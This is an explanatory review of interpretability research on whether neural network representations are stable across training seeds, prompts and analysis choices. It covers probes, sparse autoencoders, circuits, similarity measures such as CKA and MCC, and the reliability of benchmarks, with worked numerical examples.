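# Variability in Model Representations: Defect or Signal in Interpretability Research

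## What varies inside a model, and what could be at fault?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights. People don't choose the weights themselves. A training procedure adjusts them gradually until the network does well on its training data, so the people who build a language model know how it was trained but mostly don't know what it learned. Interpretability researchers try to find out by measuring the network's internal activity, but their results often change. The results may differ when someone trains the network again, or when someone repeats the analysis on the same network. Researchers disagree about whether such changes are a flaw to remove or a fact about networks worth knowing, and much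 of the disagreement depends on what exactly changed.

### The objects of study

A language model asked to answer yes or no to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of entries long. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, including "Yes" and "No". Activations differ from one question to the next even though the model's weights stay the same.

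Those activations may contain a pattern that encodes whether the statement about Canberra is true. Such a pattern is called a representation. Many researchers assume that it is a direction. If an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, this means that activations for true statements lie further along some line than activations for false ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one property.

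A probe is the simplest way to look for such a direction. The researcher collects true and false statements, records the model's activations on them, and fits a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations alone. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain this information, but later layers may not use it. One way to check is steering, in which the researcher adds the direction to the activations as the model runs and measures whether "Yes" becomes more likely.

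A probe requires the researcher to know in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, much smaller network trained to rebuild each of the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. It learns a set of directions D, called its dictionary, and approximates each activation h as h ≈ Dz, where z is a list of strengths, mostly zeros. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. On the Canberra question, the few active features might include one for capital cities and one for Australia. People, or more often other language models, supply those labels afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is active.

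Finally, a circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. To find one, they can run the model on the Canberra question, replace one component's activity with its activity on a contrasting question ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"), and measure how much the answer changes. They include a component in the circuit if replacing its activity changes the answer a lot.

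### Four sources of variation

Separately trained models differ because training involves chance. A random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. Changing the seed may change every weight in the finished model. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), a study of image models, includes a configuration in which three seeds on the same data distribution led to three different regimes, labelled aligned, inverted and unexplainable. For most language models, nobody outside the developer can run this comparison because alternative seeds are not available. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) identifies the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families as a starting point.

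Interpretability tools can also give different results from run to run on one fixed model. Two sparse autoencoders with the same design and training data but different seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries. Automated tools that write their findings in prose can vary too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses an AI agent to try to recover known decision rules built into models. On one model, five runs of the agent all recovered the correct rule and differed only in phrasing. On others, different runs could return different rules and so receive different scores.

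If two sparse autoencoders are trained on the same model and the same texts but learn different dictionaries, the differences must come from the autoencoders' own starting weights or the order in which they processed the data. The model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Training an autoencoder doesn't change the model's weights, so both autoencoders work from the same activations. (A chatbot may answer the same question differently twice because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, but the activations for a given text are fixed.) The disagreement may still be informative about the model. Its activations might have a structure that several dictionaries fit about equally well, which would be a property of the model that the disagreeing runs help to expose.

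Even with fixed weights, a model's activations change whenever its input text does, and that text includes everything earlier in the conversation. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra is Australia's capital, true or false?" ask for the same fact, but the model may process them differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts built on different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits, even when the task is the same. In such cases, the model's internal processing really does differ between prompts, although its weights are the same.

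The last source of variation is the analyst's own choices. Someone searching for a circuit must decide how to average scores over many prompts, what to substitute for a component's normal activity, and how many connections to keep. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied several such settings together, along with how they resampled the data, and found many different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. The task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. The choice of training texts for a sparse autoencoder matters too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on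 chat-formatted text had them. The paper calls this dependence undesirable in a method that people hoped would find a network's basic units of computation.

In practice, the sources of variability mix. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses an automated procedure to label one feature of one autoencoder five times, with a new sampling draw each time. One draw produced a label about capitalised proper nouns at the beginning of a text, and another produced a label about biographical information. On one of the scores used to rate such labels, the five ranged from −0.47 to +0.53. The model, autoencoder and feature stayed the same, and chance produced the differences. But relying on one draw is the analyst's choice, and a larger or differently chosen sample might have given better results.

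### Where a fault could lie

Suppose a researcher reports a circuit for the Canberra question, and a colleague who repeats the work finds a different one. If something is wrong, the fault could be in the model, the tool, or the claim the researcher based on the tool's output.

The model is at fault if it should handle equivalent questions in the same way and does not. Wu and colleagues take roughly this view of their result. They see the dependence on templates as a deep shortcoming of both current models and the usual notion of a task, because no one can list every possible wording in advance and an intervention on one circuit may fail when a new wording activates another. But an engineer who cares only about answers may see no defect if the model answers every wording correctly.

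Variation comes from the tool if it shrinks when someone improves the tool without changing the model. Wu and colleagues give an example of this too. They replaced a standard formula for scoring connections with one that better tracks how activations change between two prompts. The circuits from fresh samples of the same kind of prompt then agreed with one another at least as well as before, and often better.

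A fault in the claim is easier to miss because the model and the tool may both be sound. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, using two terms from statistics. The estimand is the quantity a researcher wants to know, and the estimator is the procedure used to approximate it. A probe estimates how well truth can be read off an activation. It cannot by itself estimate how the model's answer would change if its encoding of truth changed, which is a different estimand. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this to the field's young vocabulary, not to unreliable results.

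An overstated claim about a representation can make the representation look unstable. Suppose a model encodes truth in a plane, not along a single line. A probe trained on geography questions learns one direction in that plane, and a probe trained on arithmetic learns another. Both probes work properly and predict truth well. The only mistake is calling either direction "the truth direction", and training the probes more carefully would not correct it.

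### A change of coordinates

A fourth possibility is that nothing is at fault because only the coordinate system has changed. The numbers in an activation are coordinates, and the same point has different coordinates when the axes rotate.

A model with only two numbers in its activation is enough to show this. Its activation is (3, 1) for the Canberra question and (1, 4) for the Sydney question. To answer, the model multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of a read-out, (2, −1), and adds the products to get a score. A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". We can then rotate both activations and the read-out by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which turns any point (x, y) into (−y, x).

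| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, Canberra | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Activation, Sydney | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) |
| Read-out | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Score, Canberra | 6 − 1 = 5 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Score, Sydney | 2 − 4 = −2 | −4 + 2 = −2 |

The rotation changes every coordinate but leaves both scores the same. Any rotation R preserves the scores, in any number of dimensions. The new score is (Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh, and since RᵀR is the identity, this equals w·h, the old score. Rotation also preserves distances between activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives this as a reason for measures of similarity between networks to ignore rotations. It also gives a reason based on training. If the starting weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training paths as training on the originals. Chance then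 determines which rotation a network ends up with.

Rotating only the activations or only the read-out can change the answer. For example, applying the old read-out (2, −1) to the rotated Canberra activation (−1, 3) gives a score of −5, a confident "no". A researcher who carried a probe from one model to another without adjusting it might conclude that the second model represented true statements as false. The problem arises in practice even within one training run. Barez and colleagues note that copies of a model saved at different moments may use different coordinates, and that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one copy works less well on another.

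Some rotations do change a model's answers. Many layers contain a step that treats each number separately, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. If the example had that step before the read-out, the original activations would keep their scores of 5 and −2, because they contain no negative numbers. The rotated Sydney activation (−4, 1) would become (0, 1), its score would become 2, and the answer would flip from "no" to "yes". The individual axes therefore matter in such layers. They matter much less in the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and no operation there singles out an axis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a direct test on image classifiers. After a random rotation of the neuron axes, accuracy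 fell significantly, retraining could not restore it, and the error grew in later layers.

The rotation argument doesn't account for every disagreement between sparse autoencoders either. Two autoencoders trained on one fixed model share that model's coordinates, so their feature directions can be compared directly. Joshi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty could remix its internal strengths freely, because the second half can undo any reversible mixing in the first and produce the same reconstruction. The penalty rules out much of this. For example, rotating strengths of (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises their total size from 1 to 1.41 and so increases the penalty. But several sparse solutions can still do about equally well. A dictionary is identifiable only if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes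 such as reordering the features, and a low training error does not establish that.

### Two readings of instability

Many researchers read instability as a failure of reproducibility. They expect a finding about a model to hold when someone else repeats the work with another seed and another sample of questions. Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, produced from limited data by the model and the analysis pipeline together. If a single circuit is reported without any measure of its spread, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the model. Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to changes in things "that should not affect the results", among them seeds and paraphrases. Suppose a safety team monitors one feature as a warning sign that the model is about to state a falsehood. If that feature disappears when the team retrains the autoencoder, the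 team has reason to doubt that the feature reflected the model rather than an accident of one training run. On this view, researchers should repeat the analysis, report how much the results vary, and improve the tools until they vary less.

Others treat at least some instability as something to explain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how models develop during training, observe that every science must choose what to explain and what to set aside as noise. Researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds make that choice implicitly, by treating whatever is specific to one seed as noise to average over. If two training runs reach the same accuracy by different internal routes, averaging over them hides a difference that a theory of training should explain. The same reasoning applies to prompts. A circuit that changes with the wording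 may accurately describe a model that handles the two wordings differently, in which case a method that returned one circuit for both would be less accurate. On this reading, anyone who says that a seed or a paraphrase "should not affect the results" is making an assumption about the model, and experiments are needed to test whether either one changes the mechanism.

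## How do researchers measure whether a representation is stable?

Before computing a stability score, a researcher has to decide which differences between two results to ignore. For example, two dictionaries that list the same features in a different order should count as the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, defines this requirement formally. The researcher chooses a group of transformations, such as all reorderings or all rotations, and treats two representations as equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Under a good measure, two representations count as the same only if they are equivalent, and always if they are. Ignoring too few differences makes relabelling look like instability, while ignoring too many hides real changes.

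Which transformations a measure should ignore depends on the case. Rotations are often harmless, but Klabunde and colleagues point to word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating such an embedding destroys the meaning of the axis, so a measure that ignores rotations would be the wrong choice.

### Matching features between dictionaries

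The numbering of features in a sparse autoencoder is arbitrary. Feature 12 in one dictionary may be feature 9,041 in another, so to compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to pair up their features. They usually score a pair by the cosine similarity of its two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

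Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine without trying every possibility. That average is the matched cosine similarity:

(1/n) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on feature consistency, recommend as a standard measure, differs only in taking the size of each cosine and dropping its sign:

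MCC = (1/n) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

Here n is the number of features in the smaller dictionary. Both scores ignore the order and length of features. MCC also ignores sign, so it treats a direction and its opposite as the same feature. In most sparse autoencoders the two are active on different inputs, because strengths can only be positive. MCC also leaves out the surplus features of the larger dictionary, so a dictionary of 1,000 features that reappears whole inside one of 10,000 gets a perfect score.

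Because MCC is an average, a score of 0.75 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that three quarters match perfectly and the rest have no counterpart. For this reason, many researchers count the features whose match passes a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. This is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

Paulo and Belrose use a strict test for whether two sparse autoencoders share a feature. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its column in the dictionary, and an encoder direction, which determines when it is active. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both pair it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A simpler rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other autoencoder, even if several features share one partner.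 For the autoencoders they compared, switching to nearest neighbours hardly changed the fraction of shared features.

The choice of matching rule can greatly change how reproducible a dictionary appears. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied several rules to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of features had a decoder counterpart with similarity above 0.7 in another seed's dictionary, but only 1.7% passed a stricter test.

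With only two dictionaries, a feature either has a match or does not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turned this into a probability by training 96 sparse autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They took one as the anchor and counted how many of the other N = 95 contained a match for each of its features:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

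A feature's reappearance probability, p̂, is the fraction of the 95 dictionaries that contain a match for it. A feature counts as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer dictionaries) and stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more). With 95 comparisons, the standard error of p̂ is at most about 0.05.

Reappearance probability does not depend on the order or length of features, or on changes of angle too small to cross the threshold. In every type of autoencoder that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, raising the threshold makes more features count as unstable and fewer as stable, though the types keep roughly the same ranking. A statement such as "10% of features are unstable" therefore means little without the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues also use a looser measure, subspace overlap, which tests how well the main directions among one seed's features account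 for another seed's features. It does not detect remixing of features within the space they span.

### Comparing whole representations

Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so a direct comparison of their features makes little sense. Researchers instead give both models the same inputs and compare the overall arrangement of activations. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per entry of the first model's activation, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

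CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator has a more intuitive form. Take the dot product between every pair of inputs in the first model, do the same in the second, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add everything up. CKA is high when both models place the same inputs near one another. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, reflections, constant shifts and overall rescaling.

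Some similarity measures are sensitive to stretching one direction relative to the others. One argument for ignoring such stretching is that the next layer can undo any reversible linear change to a layer's activations, leaving the network's answers the same. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a measure that ignores all such changes fails when each activation has at least as many entries as there are inputs. The measure then gives the same score to every representation of full rank, meaning one whose rows are linearly independent. With 1,000 questions and activations of 4,000 numbers, for example, a trained model and a random one would get the same score if both representations had full rank.

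Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one representation closest to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

This distance is zero for the Canberra and Sydney activations, because undoing the quarter-turn restores the originals. Unlike CKA, the method produces the rotation, which a researcher can use to carry a probe from one model to another. In its basic form, it ignores only rotations and reflections. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) normalises the representations first, so that overall scale is ignored too. Linear regression is more permissive, since it allows any reversible linear map. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes that it is also asymmetric, so predicting X from Y can give a different score from predicting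 Y from X.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats each set of changes that a similarity measure ignores as corresponding to an observer with certain abilities. An observer who can only rotate representations may find two of them different, while one who can apply more flexible transformations finds the same information in both. How similar two models are therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the observer.

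### Comparing circuits and moving probes

Researchers compare two circuits by counting the connections they share. If E₁ and E₂ are the circuits' sets of connections, the Jaccard index is

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It falls faster than one might expect. Two circuits of 100 connections that have 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. Size matters too: a circuit of 100 connections that lies entirely inside one of 200 scores only 0.5, and two circuits that each contain 60% of a model's connections score at least 0.2 even if chosen at random, because they cannot avoid overlapping.

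The index doesn't measure how strongly each connection affects the answer, or what the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues therefore report faithfulness separately, as the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Such a check is needed because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a method could score perfectly on the index by returning the same circuit every time, regardless of the task.

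For a probe, the simplest test of stability is to fit it in one condition, freeze it, and measure its accuracy in another. The raw accuracy can mislead if the second condition is harder, so the more informative quantity is the gap

G = accuracy in condition 2 of a probe trained there − accuracy in condition 2 of the probe from condition 1

If G is large, the information is still present but the old probe can no longer decode it. If both accuracies are low, either the information is missing or a linear probe can't decode it.

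A frozen probe and CKA are sensitive to different changes. The frozen probe's predictions stay the same as long as each activation remains on the same side of its boundary, even if the activations change a lot in directions the probe doesn't use. But a rotation or a constant shift can ruin the probe's accuracy, and neither affects CKA. A retrained probe behaves much more like CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) observes that typical similarity measures don't respond to shifts, overall rescaling and rotations, and that these are nearly the same changes that leave linear decoding accuracy unaffected. So a CKA of 1 suggests that a retrained probe would work, but the frozen probe may still fail.

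### One pair of dictionaries, opposite scores

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Dictionary A consists of the four unit axes of a four-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Dictionary B is the normalised Hadamard basis:

b₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
b₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
b₃ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
b₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

These four directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between an axis and a direction in B is one entry of that direction, so every cosine is either 0.5 or -0.5.

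| Measure | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient | 0.5 |
| Features with a match at 0.7 | 0 of 4 |
| Subspace overlap | 1 |
| Linear CKA between the two coordinate descriptions | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 |
| Frozen probe for A's first feature, applied to B's coordinates | Cannot tell that feature from the other three |

To see why CKA is 1, let X hold a set of activations in A's coordinates. Their coordinates in B are Y = XB, where the columns of B are b₁ to b₄ and BᵀB is the identity. Then YᵀX = BᵀXᵀX and YᵀY = BᵀXᵀXB. Multiplying by B or Bᵀ doesn't change a matrix's norm, so all three norms in the formula equal ‖XᵀX‖ and the ratio is 1. The probe fails because it reads only the first coordinate, which in B is 1.5 for an activation of strength 3 along any of A's four axes. The probe therefore gives the same output for all four.

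The perfect scores show only that B has lost no information, so they don't establish that CKA is right and feature matching is wrong. Any four perpendicular directions of length 1 would give the same CKA, and any four independent directions would span the whole space. An MCC of 0.5 also doesn't mean that the dictionaries are half alike. In four dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.42, so 0.5 is not much better than chance. In 512 dimensions, Jedryszek and Crook calculate that the average is about 0.035, so a cosine of 0.5 would be far above chance.

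Sparsity can distinguish between A and B when they are otherwise equally good. Suppose each activation in the data uses one feature of A, as (3, 0, 0, 0) does. In B, the same activation has strengths of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). These total 6 instead of 3, so a penalty on total size strongly favours A. Many current autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, A reproduces the activation exactly, while B loses three quarters of its squared length. An activation with two unequal strengths in A, (3, 1, 0, 0), becomes (2, 1, 2, 1) in B and again uses all four features.

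But the advantage disappears if the two strengths are equal. The activation (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), which has the same number of active features and the same total size. If every activation in the data combined exactly two of A's features at equal strength, and the autoencoder could use negative strengths, A and B would be equally sparse. Two seeds that returned A and B would then both be correct by this criterion.

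Song and colleagues use a known theorem to show when sparsity is enough to determine a unique dictionary. The theorem relies on the spark condition, which holds when two different lists of strengths, each with at most k non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations using k features each, they are identical except for the order and scale of their features. In a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

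The theorem is a weaker guarantee for a language model. For a dictionary of m features with k active at a time, its varied set contains k·C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. That is 72 activations for four features with two active, but more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 features with 64 active, the size Gerasimov and colleagues used. Smaller sets may well be enough, but real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error, and the theorem assumes there is none. Even where the data favour one dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves.

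### Stability within a single representation

The measures so far compare two results. Shesha, which Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, introduced in January 2026, requires only one representation. It splits the coordinates of the activations at random into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs from each half alone, and correlates the two lists of distances by rank:

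S = average over random splits of ρ(distances from half 1, distances from half 2)

Raju uses 30 splits of the coordinates into halves. A score near 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement in both halves, and a score near 0 means that the two arrangements have little in common. This is a narrower kind of stability than the name suggests, because the researcher changes only which coordinates to look at and keeps the seed, prompts and training run the same.

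Shesha is unaffected by overall scale and the order of the coordinates, but it is sensitive to rotation by design. Raju demonstrates this by rotating one representation onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, second most and so on. CKA between the original and the rotated version stayed at 1.000, while Shesha fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, even though the rotation lost no information. In the original, each coordinate mixed many directions of variation, so either half of the coordinates represented the whole well. After the rotation, each coordinate captured a different direction, so the two halves no longer agreed.

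The main experiments cover 2,463 encoder configurations from seven domains, including language, vision, proteins and recordings from brains. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, and many of the configurations are encoders to whose output Raju applied a controlled change. The relation between similarity (CKA) and stability (Shesha) depended on the change:

| Kind of configuration | Number | Correlation of similarity and stability |
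|---|---|---|
| Random projection, feature selection, added noise and similar changes | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Encoders without such a change | 237 | +0.33 |
| Compression to the leading principal components (PCA) | 948 | −0.47 |

Keeping more components brings the compressed representation closer to the original, so CKA rises. Shesha falls because the components are uncorrelated and differ greatly in variance, and random halves of them agree less and less as more are kept. With 300 components, the vision representations had a CKA of 0.972 with the originals, while Shesha had fallen from 0.732 to −0.136.

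The first version of the abstract, from 14 January, reported a single correlation of about 0.01 across all configurations and described similarity and stability as uncorrelated. The current version does not interpret a pooled correlation, because its value depends on how many configurations of each kind are included. This is the better reading, since a strong positive correlation and a moderate negative one can average to nearly zero, which misrepresents both.

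Raju also scored 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families on six image datasets. On three of the datasets, DINOv2, a family that Meta trained on images without labels, ranked first or second for transfer but last or next to last for stability. Transfer is how well a model's representations serve a new task, estimated here with a proxy for linear-probe performance. DINOv2 was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six datasets and among the most stable families on the other, a set of satellite images.

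Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's coordinates and measured how much their accuracy varied. DINOv2's probes were among the most consistent, so its low stability score does not mean that its results are unreliable. On a dataset of flower species, DINOv2 had the lowest stability score of any model family, but its probe accuracy varied the least. Each half had enough information to identify the species, though the overall arrangement of the images differed between halves. Across all the models, a representation's suitability for the task predicted the consistency of its probes on every dataset. After Raju controlled for suitability, Shesha still added predictive information on five of the six datasets.

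A low Shesha score calls for caution when an analysis uses only some of a model's coordinates, as pruning does. For the residual stream, the score may partly reflect an orientation of the axes that doesn't affect what the model computes. Raju accepts this limitation and recommends Shesha only where the original coordinates matter to the analysis.

### Whether benchmarks pick the same winner

The scores researchers use to compare tools can also be unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In one part of the audit, Chanin trained four closely related variants of a single design, using three seeds for each, and checked which variant scored best on each of 34 metrics.

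Only nine metrics picked the same winner for all three seeds. Sixteen picked two different winners, and nine picked a different winner every time. For comparison, if each metric had chosen among the four variants at random, about two of the 34 would have been consistent and about 13 would have named three winners. The benchmark as a whole is therefore better than a lottery, but a metric that names three winners is doing no better than one. (The 34 are not independent, since many are the same test at different settings.)

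A second, stricter analysis divided the variation in each metric's scores into parts due to the choice of variant, the training seed, and fluctuations during training. The part due to the variant was clearly larger than chance would produce for only seven metrics. Four of these measure basic properties, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations. Two come from sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets to test whether a few features are enough to classify texts.

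A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that the other categories can still be recognised. When it removes 500 features, it gives the same winner for every seed. But in all the training runs of a separate, more varied set of autoencoders, the score at that setting got worse as training went on, which would imply that less training makes a better autoencoder. The metric probably lacks what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it does not capture the concept it is named after.

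Chanin also ran the tests five times on one fixed autoencoder, so any difference in scores had to come from the tests themselves. The results show how far apart two autoencoders' single scores must be before the difference can be attributed to the autoencoders. This minimum was 0.008 for sae-probes with five features, where the average score was 0.800. For TPP with 50 features removed, it was 0.083 and the average score was only 0.094, so one autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as another to reach it.

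These thresholds cover only the randomness of the test. The training seed adds more, so when someone shows that a new autoencoder beats an old one, a single training run of each can't separate a better design from a luckier seed. This matters more when the designs differ only slightly. When Chanin compared autoencoders of clearly different designs, the metrics ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44 between metrics. Among the four similar variants, the average correlation was 0.08. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders consists of small changes to an existing design, and these comparisons most need several training seeds for each version.

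## Why do many researchers treat unstable features as a fault?

Much of the concern about unstable features goes back to a result that Paulo and Belrose published in January 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights between runs. Just 30% of the features from one run also appeared in another. For this figure, they used TopK autoencoders and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched.

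Some researchers had hoped that a sparse autoencoder would list every feature in a model, so they could check safety properties such as whether the model will ever lie. That hope is hard to sustain if two runs share only 30% of their features. Someone could find no features related to lying in one dictionary, but a second run on the same activations would produce about 90,000 features with no counterpart in the first. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not an exhaustive list of the features that the model truly uses.

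Training with more seeds only slowly reduces the share of features found in a single dictionary. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features had 42% in common. (An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose worked, gave 53% for a dictionary of the same size on the same layer, so the exact percentage should not be given much weight.) With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. If every feature had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. The failures to match must therefore be concentrated in a particular group of features, while others reappear fairly reliably.

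Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that researchers would want to know about. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed more features to be active at once, and it increased with longer training.

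### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every seed produced the same dictionary, researchers would still have to choose its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any size yields "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones.

They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the combined dictionary was representing the same thing twice. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so small dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including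 one for the phrase "make sure".

Large dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, and a blue square then activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information about colour or shape.

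To look for such combinations in a large, real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder on its 49,152 feature directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Many features have recognisable components like these, but across the dictionary the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

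Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. When two dictionaries differ because an analyst asked for different levels of detail, neither has to be wrong. But this can't explain differences between two runs with identical settings.

### The case for requiring consistency

In May 2025, Song and colleagues argued that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as an essential test of a sparse autoencoder and report it alongside measures such as reconstruction error. Their reasons mostly concern how people use features after training.

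Many researchers treat unstable features as a fault partly because they make results harder to reproduce. If a paper explains a behaviour using a feature that a colleague's dictionary doesn't contain, the colleague can't easily check the explanation. Instability also adds work, because someone has to label thousands of features again after every training run. To test when labels could carry over, Song and colleagues paired features from two runs, generated a written explanation for each, and had a language model rate how similar the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while pairs between 0.19 and 0.34 scored 3.3. Reusing a label is therefore reasonable when two features match closely, but risky otherwise.

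Song and colleagues also point out that much existing work assumes stable features, including work on steering models with individual features, removing features to make a model forget something, and building circuits out of features. They argue that any circuit becomes suspect if the set of features it was built from changes from run to run.

This argument is stronger for circuits than for steering. The effect of adding a direction to a model's activations doesn't depend on whether another autoencoder would have found the same direction. But a circuit is supposed to describe how the model produces its answer. If two dictionaries lead to different circuits for the same model and prompts, a reader who sees only one circuit can't tell which parts of it would appear again in another run.

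### When sparsity determines the dictionary

Demanding consistent features makes sense only if some method can produce them. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions, so its dictionary can generally reproduce one activation in many ways. Song and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes the spark condition, which rules this out as long as at most k features are active.

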